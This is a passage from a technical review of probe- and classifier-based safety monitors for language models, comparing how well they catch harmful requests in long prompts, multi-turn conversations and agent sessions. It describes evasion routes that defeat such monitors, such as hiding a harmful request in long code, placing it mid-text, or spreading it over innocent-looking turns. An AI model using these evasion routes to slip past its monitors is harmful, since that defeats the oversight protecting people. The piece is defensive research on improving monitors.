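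On short prompts, the six probes miss between 8% and 14% of attacks. If the test set contained 431 short attacks, which fits the percentages, the attention probe missed 43 and the rolling attention probe missed 37. A developer could easily attribute that difference to chance. The attention probe raised fewer false alarms on ordinary short prompts, 0.3% compared with 0.7%. A developer could not tell from these results that one of these probes misses nearly nine out of ten long attacks.

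The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, so comparing the two FNR columns does not isolate the effect of length. The text classifiers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed a slightly smaller share of the long attacks than of the short ones, so the requests in the long set are probably not much harder to recognise. Flash Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones, while flagging almost no harmless long prompts. Its errors resemble those of the attention probe, although it receives text and has no separate aggregation rule.

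### Changing the rule after training

Two pairs of probes in the table isolate the effect of the aggregation rule better than the mean and attention probes do, because the attention probe also has a small neural network and learned weights. In one pair, the mean and EMA probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores at inference. Switching from the average to the highest moving average cut the miss rate on long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73% but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55%. On short prompts, the miss rate fell only from 13.69% to 11.37%, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic stayed at about 1%.

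In the other pair, both probes were trained with attention, and one switched to MultiMax after training. The switch reduced the miss rate on long prompts from 87.88% to zero, but it also raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from zero to 44%. The miss rate on short prompts fell by less than two percentage points.

Neither pair is perfectly controlled, because Kramár and colleagues selected the seed and threshold again after each change of rule, so the two probes in a pair may have different weights. This hardly matters for the mean probe, whose weighted error over all the test sets was 6.4% for the median seed and 6.1% for the best. Seed selection therefore cannot explain a fall in misses from 99% to 2%.

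Attention probes vary more across seeds. The selected seed had a weighted test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 had 1.8%. The best seed probably missed far fewer long attacks, since these misses are the selected probe's largest error, but its results on the short validation prompts gave no reason to choose it. The 87.88% figure therefore applies to one trained probe, and another attention probe with the same design could do better.

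Cunningham and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*. On bioweapons requests, their mean probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested, which requires 0.6% of the guarded model's computation. The EMA probe, trained the same way, ranked between language models that require 2% and 9% of that computation.

The EMA probe's weights come from averages over short prompts, yet it still gave high scores to tokens in harmful passages among 900,000 tokens of code. The activations must therefore still have carried enough information to detect nearly all of the attacks. The mean probe had the same kind of token scores but lost the signal by averaging them.

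The false-alarm rate rose with prompt length, but more slowly than it would if errors were independent. If the ordinary short prompts were also under 10,000 tokens, the long ones were at least 90 times as long. With an independent 1.01% chance of a false alarm in each of 90 segments, about 60% of long prompts would trigger at least one. The EMA probe's measured rate was 13.55%. The lower measured rate is consistent with stray high scores clustering together.

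Each additional head adds another maximum, which gives a stray score another chance to count. A probe trained and used with MultiMax flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts with 10 heads and 82.14% with 20. The 20-head version had flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short prompts. Even if each long prompt gave it 90 independent chances to flag at that rate, it would flag only 64% of them, so the code in the long prompts probably produced higher scores than anything in the short ones.

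Switching a probe to a hard maximum after training causes fewer false alarms if the probe was trained with rolling windows. When Kramár and colleagues applied MultiMax to a 10-head probe trained with rolling attention, it missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of harmless long prompts. With 20 heads, the false alarm rate was 6.53%. The same switch after ordinary attention training had produced a 44% false alarm rate. Rolling windows probably help because a misleading token shares attention weight with only nine others, so training is more likely to lower its score.

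### What a stricter threshold changes

Some of the false alarms in the table come from the choice of threshold. In the earlier version of the study, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, Kramár and colleagues accepted one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary short prompts only if it reduced misses by more than 50 percentage points. These stricter thresholds give a second pair of error rates for each design.

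| Probe | Long FNR / FPR, miss counts 5 | Long FNR / FPR, miss counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% / 0.5% | 100.00% / 0.00% |
| Attention | 87.88% / 0.0% | 92.21% / 0.00% |
| EMA | 1.73% / 13.55% | 4.76% / 4.19% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% / 1.23% | 9.96% / 0.37% |
| AlphaEvolve's max-and-min | 4.76% / 1.72% | 30.30% / 0.25% |
| Trained with rolling attention, used with MultiMax | 1.73% / 1.85% | 4.76% / 0.49% |
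| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0% / 43.97% | 2.16% / 3.82% |

The attention-trained MultiMax probe changed most between the two thresholds. At the first, it flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts, which would make it useless for most purposes. At the second, it flagged 3.82% of them and still caught about 98% of the attacks, but its miss rate on short prompts rose from 8.35% to 24.13%.

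AlphaEvolve's probe, by contrast, looks almost as good as the rolling attention probe at the first threshold but misses three times as many long attacks at the second. Its low miss rate at the first threshold is also weaker evidence that a design can carry over from short prompts to long ones, because the search that produced the probe used some long prompts.

The mean and attention probes miss most long attacks at both thresholds, even the looser one. With a much lower threshold, they might catch more, but the study does not report how many harmless prompts they would then flag.

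A separate threshold for long prompts might help. If the same trained MultiMax probe could use the looser threshold on short prompts and the stricter one on long prompts, it would miss 8.35% of short attacks and 2.16% of long ones, with false alarms on 3.82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not test this combination, and the results for the two thresholds may come from different probes because of seed selection. But a developer could try it with some long validation prompts, without training on any long prompts.

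A classifier can fail on long prompts and still score well on the weighted average that the study uses to rank classifiers. With a weight of 1 for misses, the attention probe has a test error of 0.94%, although it misses 92% of long attacks. The rolling attention probe misses 10% of them, and its test error is 0.88%. The attention probe ranks third out of fifteen classifiers, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misses on long prompts barely affect the score because false alarms on ordinary prompts carry so much weight. A developer who cares about long prompts has to look at their miss rate separately.

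### How many attacks the percentages represent

Kramár and colleagues generated 2,147 long attacks and list 1,718 of them in their test split. They also report removing 1,711 of the 2,147 because the same harmful requests appeared in the short training data, which left 436. Neither 1,718 nor 436 fits the published miss rates. The EMA probe's published rate is 1.73%, but 29 misses out of 1,718 would be 1.69% and 30 would be 1.75%, while 7 misses out of 436 would be 1.61% and 8 would be 1.83%.

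Almost all of the published miss rates match a whole number of misses in a test set of 231 attacks. The EMA probe's 1.73% is 4 misses, the rolling attention probe's 3.03% is 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.06% is 14, and the attention probe's 87.88% is 203. The rates for the stricter thresholds also match. The exception is an attention probe trained on long prompts, which missed 1.34% and may have been tested on a different set.

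The number 231 is inferred from these percentages. If it is correct, that is good in one respect, because a test set smaller than 436 could consist entirely of prompts that passed the filter. Without the filter, about four-fifths of the long attacks would repeat requests from the training data.

A sample of 231 is large enough to show that the attention probe fails, but too small to rank the better classifiers. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.7% to 4.4% for the EMA probe (4 misses), 1.5% to 6.1% for a classifier with 7 misses, 2.7% to 8.3% for AlphaEvolve's probe (11 misses), and 3.6% to 9.9% for Flash (14 misses). These intervals overlap, while the attention probe's interval, 83% to 92%, is far above all of them. Even a probe that missed none could have a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%.

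The calculation assumes the attacks are independent. If the same harmful request appears in several prompts at different positions, or if prompts share repositories, the true uncertainty is larger.

False alarms are also few. The rolling attention probe flagged 10 of the 812 harmless long prompts (1.23%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.3%), and Flash flagged 6 (0.7%). It is not clear from this evidence whether the probe or Flash is better on long prompts, though the probe takes far less compute to run.

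To estimate how much the ranking of probes depends on the seeds, Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure with other sets of 100 seeds. The rolling attention probe had a lower weighted test error than the attention probe in more than 99.6% of cases, but a lower error than AlphaEvolve's probe in only 51%. These percentages do not account for the limited number of test prompts, which stayed the same throughout.

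### Separating dilution from length

The Gemini study used only short prompts and prompts near the maximum length, so it cannot show how the failure develops in between. It also cannot separate two possible causes. Harmless text might obscure the harmful request, or the language model might work less well on very long inputs.

The *LongGuard* experiments tested text classifiers and address both questions. The researchers hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text at eight total lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest texts would be roughly 40,000 tokens, far shorter than the Gemini prompts. The researchers first removed every piece of Wikipedia text that any of a set of safety classifiers labeled unsafe, so that the filler would not add harmful material.

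Classifiers can miss unsafe passages in texts far shorter than a million tokens. Averaged over 13 classifiers, the share of unsafe texts caught fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768. The results for the individual models show that much of this loss came early, with the average at about 64% at 1,024 words, 45% at 4,096 and 33% at 16,384.

When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the filler, as in the attention measurements described earlier, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68% over the same range. Length alone therefore accounts for a drop of about 18 percentage points, compared with 51 with harmless filler. The difference suggests that dilution causes roughly two-thirds of the loss. This split is approximate because a text made of hundreds of copies of one passage is unusual in other ways and could itself confuse a classifier.

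A further experiment supports dilution as the main cause. On texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, six of the classifiers caught 48% of the unsafe passages. When the models could attend only to the unsafe passage and the surrounding instructions, the share rose to 70%. When they could instead attend to the same amount of randomly chosen filler, it fell to 24%, so giving the models less to process did not help by itself. The classifiers still missed 30% of the unsafe passages with all of the filler hidden, so length does not explain every miss on a long text.

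The models differ widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an open classifier from OpenAI, fell from 84% to 69%, while LlamaGuard3-8B, from Meta, fell from 66% to 15%. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of unsafe passages at the shortest length and almost none at the longest, where about 40% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. Gemini's range of 6% to 55% missed is therefore not unusual. The Gemini models were also classifying much longer text.

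Wikipedia articles are an unusual place to hide a harmful request, so the researchers repeated part of the test with other filler. With program code, the average share of harmful requests caught by six classifiers fell from 84% at the shortest length to 49% at the longest. With real chatbot conversations, it fell from 69% to 27%. Code diluted the signal less than conversation did, which matters for comparisons with the Gemini study, which used only code as filler.

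*LongGuard* also finds that position strongly affects detection. In user prompts of 16,384 words, the classifiers' detection rate was about 31 percentage points higher for unsafe passages at the beginning or end than for those in the middle. At 256 words, the difference was about 7 points. Two of the three positions in the Gemini study are at the very beginning or end of the prompt. The miss rates for Gemini's text classifiers might therefore be higher for requests in the middle, though Kramár and colleagues do not break down their results by position.

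One remedy for text classifiers is to split a long text into segments, classify each one and flag the text if any segment is unsafe. This takes the maximum over windows, much like the rules that worked for probes, and has a similar trade-off. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 32,768 words, using 256-word segments raised the six classifiers' average F1 score from 40 to 78. A refined version, which adjusts the segment length and rechecks only texts that first appear safe, raised the false-alarm rate across all lengths from 17% to 29%.

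These results do not apply directly to probes, because the text classifiers base their output on the last token, while a windowed probe can use the scores at the harmful passage. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found a similar decline with length in an activation-based classifier that also relies on the last token. Its AUROC fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

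### Measurements on long agent sessions

More recently, Alfano and colleagues tested probes on recorded sessions in which an AI agent carries out a user's requests. The test set contains 6,282 sessions with a median length of 19,200 tokens and a maximum of 221,100. Unlike the probes in the Gemini study, these were trained on sessions of the same lengths as the test sessions.

The main probe is recurrent and updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. Training determines what the memory keeps and what it replaces, so past tokens don't have to count permanently, as they would in an average. It was compared with an attention probe and a small neural network that scores each token separately. With all three, the system flags a session as soon as any token's score exceeds the threshold for that part of the session.

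| Probe | FNR / FPR, stricter threshold | FNR / FPR, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 19.8% / 0.98% | 5.9% / 5.44% |
| Separate score for each token | 24.3% / 0.98% | 7.3% / 5.27% |
| Attention | 29.0% / 1.04% | 7.0% / 6.02% |

The attention probe performs worst at the stricter threshold, but it doesn't fail nearly as badly as in the Gemini comparison. The difference may be partly due to training on long sessions and partly due to shorter test sessions. Continuous checking also helps, whereas the verdict in the Gemini comparison depended on the average over the entire prompt.

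The sessions are also an easier test of dilution than their length suggests. In the part of the test set that came from simulated attacks and outside suppliers, only 91 of 1,369 harmful sessions had no harmful passage in the first 8,000 tokens. Even a 200,000-token session can therefore give the probe an early chance to flag it. The 93% that the attention probe caught at the looser threshold is not evidence that it would find a single harmful request after 200,000 tokens of harmless work.

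A more direct test measures how well a probe separates harmful from harmless passages as the preceding text gets longer. Alfano and colleagues found that their probes and the language models used for comparison both got worse. The recurrent probe stayed ahead at every length, but only 29 sessions had passages preceded by at least 128,000 tokens. The content of the sessions also changed with length, so length may not be the only cause of the decline.

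Learned attention weights can perform poorly for a reason other than dilution. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that an attention probe on model answers did worse than a mean probe, particularly on longer answers. The paper suggests that training does little to teach the probe which tokens matter when examples of one class are rare. Balancing the classes and penalising large weights more strongly narrowed but did not close the gap on long answers. A mean probe has no attention weights to learn, so it can do better when the evidence is spread through the text or there are few training examples.

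Alfano and colleagues tested harmless text at the same lengths as the Gemini study, using the ordinary coding sessions mentioned earlier, which run to 1.02 million tokens. At the looser threshold, the recurrent probe's false-alarm rate on these sessions was 0.56%, compared with 0.65% for the separate token scores and 1.62% for the attention probe. Among sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, it also flagged fewer than the other two did. But the longest harmful session was 221,100 tokens, so these results don't show how many attacks the recurrent probe would miss in a million-token prompt.

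## How training shapes what a probe catches

An aggregation rule can only combine the token scores that the trained probe produces. Training usually starts from one label for a whole prompt or exchange, and in a harmful exchange that label is wrong for most of the tokens. *Safe responses matter* (2026) notes that a model's harmful answer can contain many harmless tokens, and that the label does not show which ones they are.

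### What a whole-exchange label teaches

If training compares every token's score with the label of its exchange, the probe learns how often a passage occurs in harmful exchanges, and not whether the passage itself is harmful. Suppose that a share π of the training exchanges with a particular opening are harmful. If the probe gives the opening a probability p, its average loss there is

−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

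This is lowest at p = π. The probe learns to rate the shared opening described earlier at 50% because one of the two exchanges that begin with it is harmful. If three out of four were harmful, the probe would learn to rate the same harmless words at 75%.

A mean probe avoids this contradiction because training compares the label with the average score for the whole exchange. But as in sound detection, training then pushes up every token's score in a harmful exchange equally. If the exchange has 900 harmless tokens and 100 harmful ones, 90% of the push goes to harmless tokens. Training on harmless exchanges pushes the scores of similar tokens back down, so the probe can still learn the difference, but much of the training signal cancels out.

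### Smoothed scores and a weighted loss

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of a linear probe. First, they replaced each token score with the average of the latest 16:

z̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Second, they gave each position its own weight in the loss. If ℓₜ is the cross-entropy loss of the smoothed score z̄ₜ against the exchange's label, the total loss is

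L = w₁₆ℓ₁₆ + w₁₇ℓ₁₇ + … + wₙℓₙ

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (e^(z̄₁₆/τ) + … + e^(z̄ₙ/τ))

The temperature τ is 1, and the sums start at token 16, the first position with a full window. The weights are large at positions that look harmful and close to zero at those that look harmless. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights to combine the token scores into a single score. Here the weights combine the losses instead, so the probe still scores each token separately and can monitor an answer as the model writes it.

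The table shows the effect in a toy example with two exchanges of 1,000 positions each. The probe scores the harmful exchange correctly but raises a short false alarm in the harmless one. The example ignores the gradual rise and fall that smoothing would cause at the edges of a passage.

| Exchange | Weight on the +3 positions | Weighted loss | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 900 positions at −3, 100 at +3 | 97.8% | 0.11 | 2.75 |
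| Harmless: 980 positions at −3, 20 at +3 | 89.2% | 2.72 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, the correct scores produce a high loss because the scores at 900 harmless positions don't match the label "harmful". The false alarm produces hardly any loss, although in deployment it would be enough to block the answer. With softmax weights, the correct scores produce a low loss and the false alarm produces a high one. Weights based on a score's absolute value would not work, because they would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening strongly negative scores.

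Because the weights depend on the scores, training can also lower the loss by moving weight from one position to another. The gradient for a smoothed score is

wₜ [(pₜ − y) + (ℓₜ − L)/τ]

where pₜ is the probability at that position and y is the label, 1 or 0. A positive gradient means that training lowers the score. For the opening of the harmful exchange, the bracket is −0.95 + 2.93, or about +2, so training lowers the opening's score even though the exchange is harmful. In the harmless exchange, the bracket for the low-scoring positions is about −2.6. Training therefore raises their scores slightly, which draws weight away from the false alarm. Alfano and colleagues use the same loss but treat the weights as constants, which removes both effects.

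Cunningham and colleagues also found that the weighted loss did better than two alternatives. The first uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token, which matches how a streaming monitor works. But the error at each token then adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring position so far, which can make training difficult. The second starts training with ordinary predictions and gradually shifts to using the highest probability so far.

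### What the tests of this method show

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with neither change, each change alone, and both changes. Attacks succeeded less often with either change alone, and least often with both. Detection improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens, then worsened.

Their best probe combined both changes with activations from every layer. With the threshold again set to allow refusals of 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people.

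The attack success rate may understate the share of harmful answers that the probe missed. An attack counted as successful if automated graders found the model's answer harmful and the probe never flagged the exchange. A flag counted as a successful defence even if it came before anything harmful. If the 7,000 exchanges include attempts that Claude refused or answered uselessly, the probe missed more than 1.4% of the harmful answers.

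For this test, Cunningham and colleagues cut contexts to at most 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the length Gemini accepts, so the test did not measure how the method performs on million-token prompts. There is also reason to expect problems if a developer trains on such prompts with the same settings, because the weights add up to 1 over the whole exchange. Harmless text can therefore dilute a harmful passage in the loss, as it does in a verdict. In the toy example, 100 harmful positions would have about two-thirds of the weight at 20,000 positions, half at about 40,000 and only 4% at a million.

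A lower temperature would delay this. Alfano and colleagues use τ = 0.1, which makes the loss depend almost entirely on the highest scores. They compute the weights within each short labelled passage instead of over a whole session. They also tried averaging scores over four tokens when searching over probe designs, but their main probe uses unsmoothed scores.

The two teams also got different results from adding data. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their exchanges because further examples did not improve the linear probe. Alfano and colleagues kept seeing gains up to about a million labelled passages. Their recurrent probe and the one that scores each token separately did about equally well at 10,000 passages, but the recurrent probe gained more from additional data. A linear probe may have too few adjustable weights to benefit from a very large data set.

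### The objection that a few alarming words decide the verdict

Cunningham et al. also report that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers they compared it with. He et al., a group that includes Cunningham, argue that the training loss is partly to blame. The false alarms persisted even though the training data already contained many harmless scientific conversations. He et al. say a loss that concentrates on the highest scores rewards reacting to technical terms, a problem they also see with the softmax and maximum rules.

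Their remedy keeps the 16-token averages but trains on a single score, the mean of the eight highest windows:

S = (z̄₍₁₎ + z̄₍₂₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎) / 8

Here z̄₍₁₎ is the highest window average, z̄₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. A harmful exchange gets a high score only if eight windows have high averages. Training on a harmless exchange lowers all eight of its highest averages together. Using eight windows worked better than using four or sixteen.

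This requirement does not ensure that the evidence comes from separate parts of a conversation. In the published formula, a new window starts at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and the top eight windows can all come from one passage of 23 tokens. A single stray token raises 16 consecutive windows by the same amount, so it raises the average of the top eight as much as it raises the highest window alone. A 16-token burst raises the average seven-eighths as much as it raises the highest window.

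The second part of the remedy is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2)

μ = Σ pₜz̄ₜ / Σ pₜ

V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

V is the variance of the window scores, with more weight on windows that look harmful. Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss for harmless exchanges only. He and colleagues exclude harmful exchanges because these can contain several separate harmful passages, and applying the penalty to them often made detection worse. The penalty discourages uneven scores regardless of the order of the windows, although He and colleagues describe it as favouring evidence that forms a continuous stretch. In the harmless exchange of the toy example, V is about 2.8, so the penalty adds only 0.03 to a loss of about 3.

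He and colleagues compared their method with mean, softmax, attention and rolling attention probes, with Anthropic's smoothed and weighted loss, and with fine-tuned language models. The table gives log-space AUROC for some of these methods, averaged over two biology test sets.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 0.565 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
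| Anthropic's loss | 0.654 | 0.609 | 0.705 |
| Anthropic's loss with variance penalty | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.728 |
| Top eight windows | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.829 |
| Top eight windows with variance penalty | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.846 |

Most of the gain comes from the top-eight rule. The rolling attention probe that He and colleagues define has one set of attention weights, while the one in the Gemini study has ten.

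The paper's headline result is a 35.55% gain over Anthropic's loss in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The paper doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. It is probably in points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported alongside it equals the difference between the two Llama results in the table (82.15 and 65.35). If so, the probe trained with Anthropic's loss caught at most 64% of the harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Ordinary AUROC rose by only 0.8 points, from 97.4% to 98.2%, so reporting it alone would have hidden nearly all of the improvement.

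As the objection predicts, the log-space AUROC on Qwen3 rose more when both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology (about 32 points) than when the harmless examples were ordinary chats (7 points). On Gemma 2, however, the old softmax probe scored 0.731 on the biology conversations, almost as high as the new method's 0.740.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On chemical weapons, the new method beat Anthropic's loss by 1.7 to 2.8 points, though on Llama the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, it gained about 1 point or less, and some simple probes did better. On Llama, the new method averaged 0.665 over the six test sets, compared with 0.697 for the attention probe and 0.671 for the mean probe. These conversations average about 300 tokens, and He and colleagues suggest that short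 texts and loosely defined labels both reduce the method's advantage. Selecting eight windows probably also reduces it, because this ignores most of the tokens on which a conversation's stakes depend.

The biology and chemistry exchanges average only about 3,000 tokens. The top-eight rule should resist dilution in longer texts, since harmless windows cannot lower the eight highest scores. But harmless text has far more chances to produce eight high-scoring windows in a million-token prompt, and He and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

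### Replacing the labels

Both of these methods keep the exchange's label and change which tokens it affects most. A third method, from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, gradually replaces the label with a separate target for each token. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful answer has the target 1. After each pass, the system looks at where the probe's own score rose and sets

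qₜ = β + (1 − β)cₜ

where cₜ is the share of the total rise that has happened by token t. As training continues, β falls and the target depends more on cₜ. If 10% of the rise happens in the opening and β has fallen to 0.5, the opening's target is 0.55. At β = 0 it would be 0.1. Harmless answers keep a target of 0 throughout.

Using the probe's own scores to locate the start of the harm requires no extra labelling, but it means the probe is trained partly on its own predictions. If its score first rises at a harmless technical term, the next pass will treat that term as the start of the harm. Training also penalises falling scores, so the probe's score may be slow to drop when a suspicious beginning turns out to be harmless. Wei and colleagues train on prompts and answers of up to 4,096 tokens combined.

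### Which activations the probe uses

In the Anthropic tests, attacks succeeded more often as the probe used fewer layers. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of an all-layer probe as a limitation of their single-layer Gemini study. Alfano and colleagues also use a single layer, but their probe adds a small neural network and a memory, so its good results do not show that one layer is enough for a linear probe.

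A probe can also learn which layers to use. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tests probes that learn weights for both tokens and layers in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot messages labelled for toxicity, the best of these probes had an F1 score of 84.5, compared with 77.8 for a method that reuses the model's output scores. ADTGuard selects a different set of layers for each token. The language model computes all of its layers anyway, so this selection saves computation only in the probe.

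What a probe catches also depends on which activations it reads. Each layer of a model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes use. He and colleagues found that probes worked better on the separate outputs. On chemical weapons, probes on the neural networks' outputs scored 7 to 12 points higher in log-space AUROC than probes on the residual stream, depending on the model. On biology, the attention outputs were best for Llama and Gemma, and the neural networks' outputs were best for Qwen. Because the best choice varied with both subject and model, a developer has to compare the options again for each new probe.

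### Training on long prompts

Training a probe on long prompts is the most direct way to prepare it for them. When Kramár and colleagues did this with an attention probe, it missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% after training on short prompts alone. An attention probe can therefore learn to find a short request among nearly a million tokens of code. This is consistent with the earlier calculation of how attention weights must grow with length.

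The rolling attention probe missed 3.03% without long training prompts, but this figure and the 1.34% do not come from the same number of test cases. The 1.34% matches 23 misses out of 1,718, the number of long attacks the study lists in its test split, while the other miss rates fit a total of 231. The long-trained probe's false-alarm rate of 1.17% does not match the 812 harmless long prompts, since nine false alarms would be 1.11% and ten would be 1.23%.

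If the 1,718 attacks include the repeats of training requests described earlier, the long-trained probe had an easier test. Even if they don't, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate (23 of 1,718) is about 0.9% to 2.0%, which overlaps the rolling attention probe's 1.5% to 6.1%. The evidence shows that long training repairs the attention probe, but not that long training works better than changing the aggregation rule.

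For Kramár and colleagues, training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive as training on short ones, mainly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. With the dimensions that Cunningham and colleagues give for Gemma 3 27B, and two bytes per number, a million-token prompt's activations take about 8 gigabytes for one layer and about 377 gigabytes for all 46. Kramár and colleagues had to move data in and out continually and write their own loading software. For short prompts, they could load the whole training set once.

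The extra cost matters more when a developer trains many probes. Training a probe is cheap compared with training a language model, so a company might readily pay 22 times as much for one final probe. That increase would be harder to justify for 100 seeds of every design, or for the roughly 2,500 designs in the AlphaEvolve search. The cost also recurs, because each new language model needs a new probe. A developer could search for a good design on short prompts and then train only that design on long ones, but the study does not include a rolling attention probe trained this way.

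Sessions of intermediate length are easier to train on. Alfano and colleagues trained on 52,387 conversations of up to 221,200 tokens each, which totaled 2.1 billion tokens. The same amount of text would make only about 2,300 prompts of 900,000 tokens each.

### How much the random seed matters

In the Gemini study, choosing the best of 100 random seeds on the validation data lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, though the gain for a typical design was only 0.3 points. Switching from the mean probe to the rolling attention probe, using the median seed for both, lowered the error from 6.4% to 2.7%. Kramár and colleagues describe the benefit of a better design as more than 13 times that of choosing a seed. This ratio is based on the typical gain, and it falls to about five if the average gain is used instead.

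The benefit of seed selection also varies between designs. It lowered the rolling attention probe's error only from 2.7% to 2.6%. For a less stable design, trained with 20 rolling attention heads and used with MultiMax, it lowered the error from 7.6% to 4.5%. For the EMA probe, the selected seed's error was 8.6%, slightly worse than the median seed's 8.4%.

On the public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues estimated that probe design had about ten times the effect of the random seed. This overstates the importance of design, because they had tuned their training settings for larger probes, and their linear probe did much worse than a logistic regression, also a linear classifier, from earlier work. The best seed improved AUROC by 0.011 on average, while the attention probe's median lead over that logistic regression was about 0.03.

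The short validation prompts were not enough to identify the attention probe's best seed. Kramár and colleagues set aside 429 long attacks and 202 harmless long prompts for validation but did not use them to choose seeds. Doing so would require running each trained probe on long prompts, but not training on them.

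## Harm that builds up over conversations and agent sessions

Each long attack in the Gemini study hides one complete request among harmless code, and that request is recognisably harmful when read alone. In conversations and agent sessions, harm can also be spread over turns that each look acceptable. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out who works in a company's accounts department, then to copy the design of the company's login page, then to draft an email about expired passwords. Each task has ordinary uses, but together, coming from someone outside the company, they suggest a phishing campaign.

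### What a short window can detect

Rolling attention and the EMA both score a conversation by its highest-scoring short run of tokens. Text elsewhere in the conversation doesn't change that score, which helps catch a hidden request but also means that evidence from separate passages doesn't add up. For example, if the threshold is 0 and a conversation contains two questionable passages that score −1 each, the highest window still scores −1, as it would with only one of them, and the conversation isn't flagged.

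MultiMax can do better here because its heads can respond to different passages. For example, one head might give the first passage +2 and another give the second passage +2, with both giving 0 to everything else. If the probe then adds a constant of −3, either passage alone scores −1 and the two together score +1. But the probe would also flag a conversation in which the two passages belong to unrelated projects.

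This example treats each passage's score as independent of the rest of the conversation, which is not true of a real language model. When a user writes "now run it on their server", attention can bring information from earlier turns about whose server it is into the activation for "server". Each activation in a 10-token window may therefore carry some information from the whole conversation. A short-window rule can catch harm that depends on earlier turns if the language model has connected the turns and the probe has learned to recognise the connection. A probe trained on single prompts has few chances to learn this.

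A turn's activations also don't depend on later turns, so an innocent-looking opening keeps its low score whatever the user asks for later. Evidence of harm can only appear at the turn that makes the harm recognizable, or after it.

### Gemini's multi-turn conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious over several turns. They also tested the probes on similar security conversations that never turn malicious.

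| Classifier | FNR, multi-turn attacks | FPR, look-alike conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| AlphaEvolve's max-and-min probe | 32.05% | 6.56% |
| Rolling attention probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| EMA probe | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |

These attacks end in an openly malicious request, so a window rule could catch them from the last turn alone, which makes the test easier than one in which no turn looks harmful. The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of the conversations, compared with 9% of short single prompts. The mean probe missed 63%, compared with 14%, probably because the harmless early turns diluted the malicious ending.

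The EMA probe has the lowest miss rate in the table, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless look-alike conversations. If attacks and look-alikes were equally common, only 56% of its flags would be correct, compared with 87% for the rolling attention probe. The EMA probe has a very short memory, so it cannot add up evidence from several turns. It seems to react to individual suspicious phrases, which become more likely as a conversation about security goes on. It flagged 16.78% of the short hard negatives, and eight independent chances at that rate would produce a flag in 77% of conversations, close to the measured 75%. The rolling attention probe's false positive rate rose much less, from 6.71% on the short hard negatives to 11.48% on the longer conversations.

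These figures come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 harmless look-alike conversations, which add up to the 320 multi-turn test cases that Kramár and colleagues list. If those counts are right, the rolling attention probe flagged 7 of the 61 harmless conversations (95% confidence interval about 6% to 22%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 12 (about 12% to 31%). That difference is too uncertain to establish which raises fewer false alarms. The difference in misses is clearer, since Flash missed 35 of the 259 attacks (10% to 18%) and the probe missed 68 (21% to 32%).

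Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were multi-turn attacks, and the validation set contained no multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues say they also trained on harmless multi-turn conversations, but their breakdown of the training set lists none. With so few examples, the probes had little chance to learn how an escalating conversation differs from a long discussion of security. The results may therefore reflect the training data more than the limits of each rule.

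### Labelling the parts of a session

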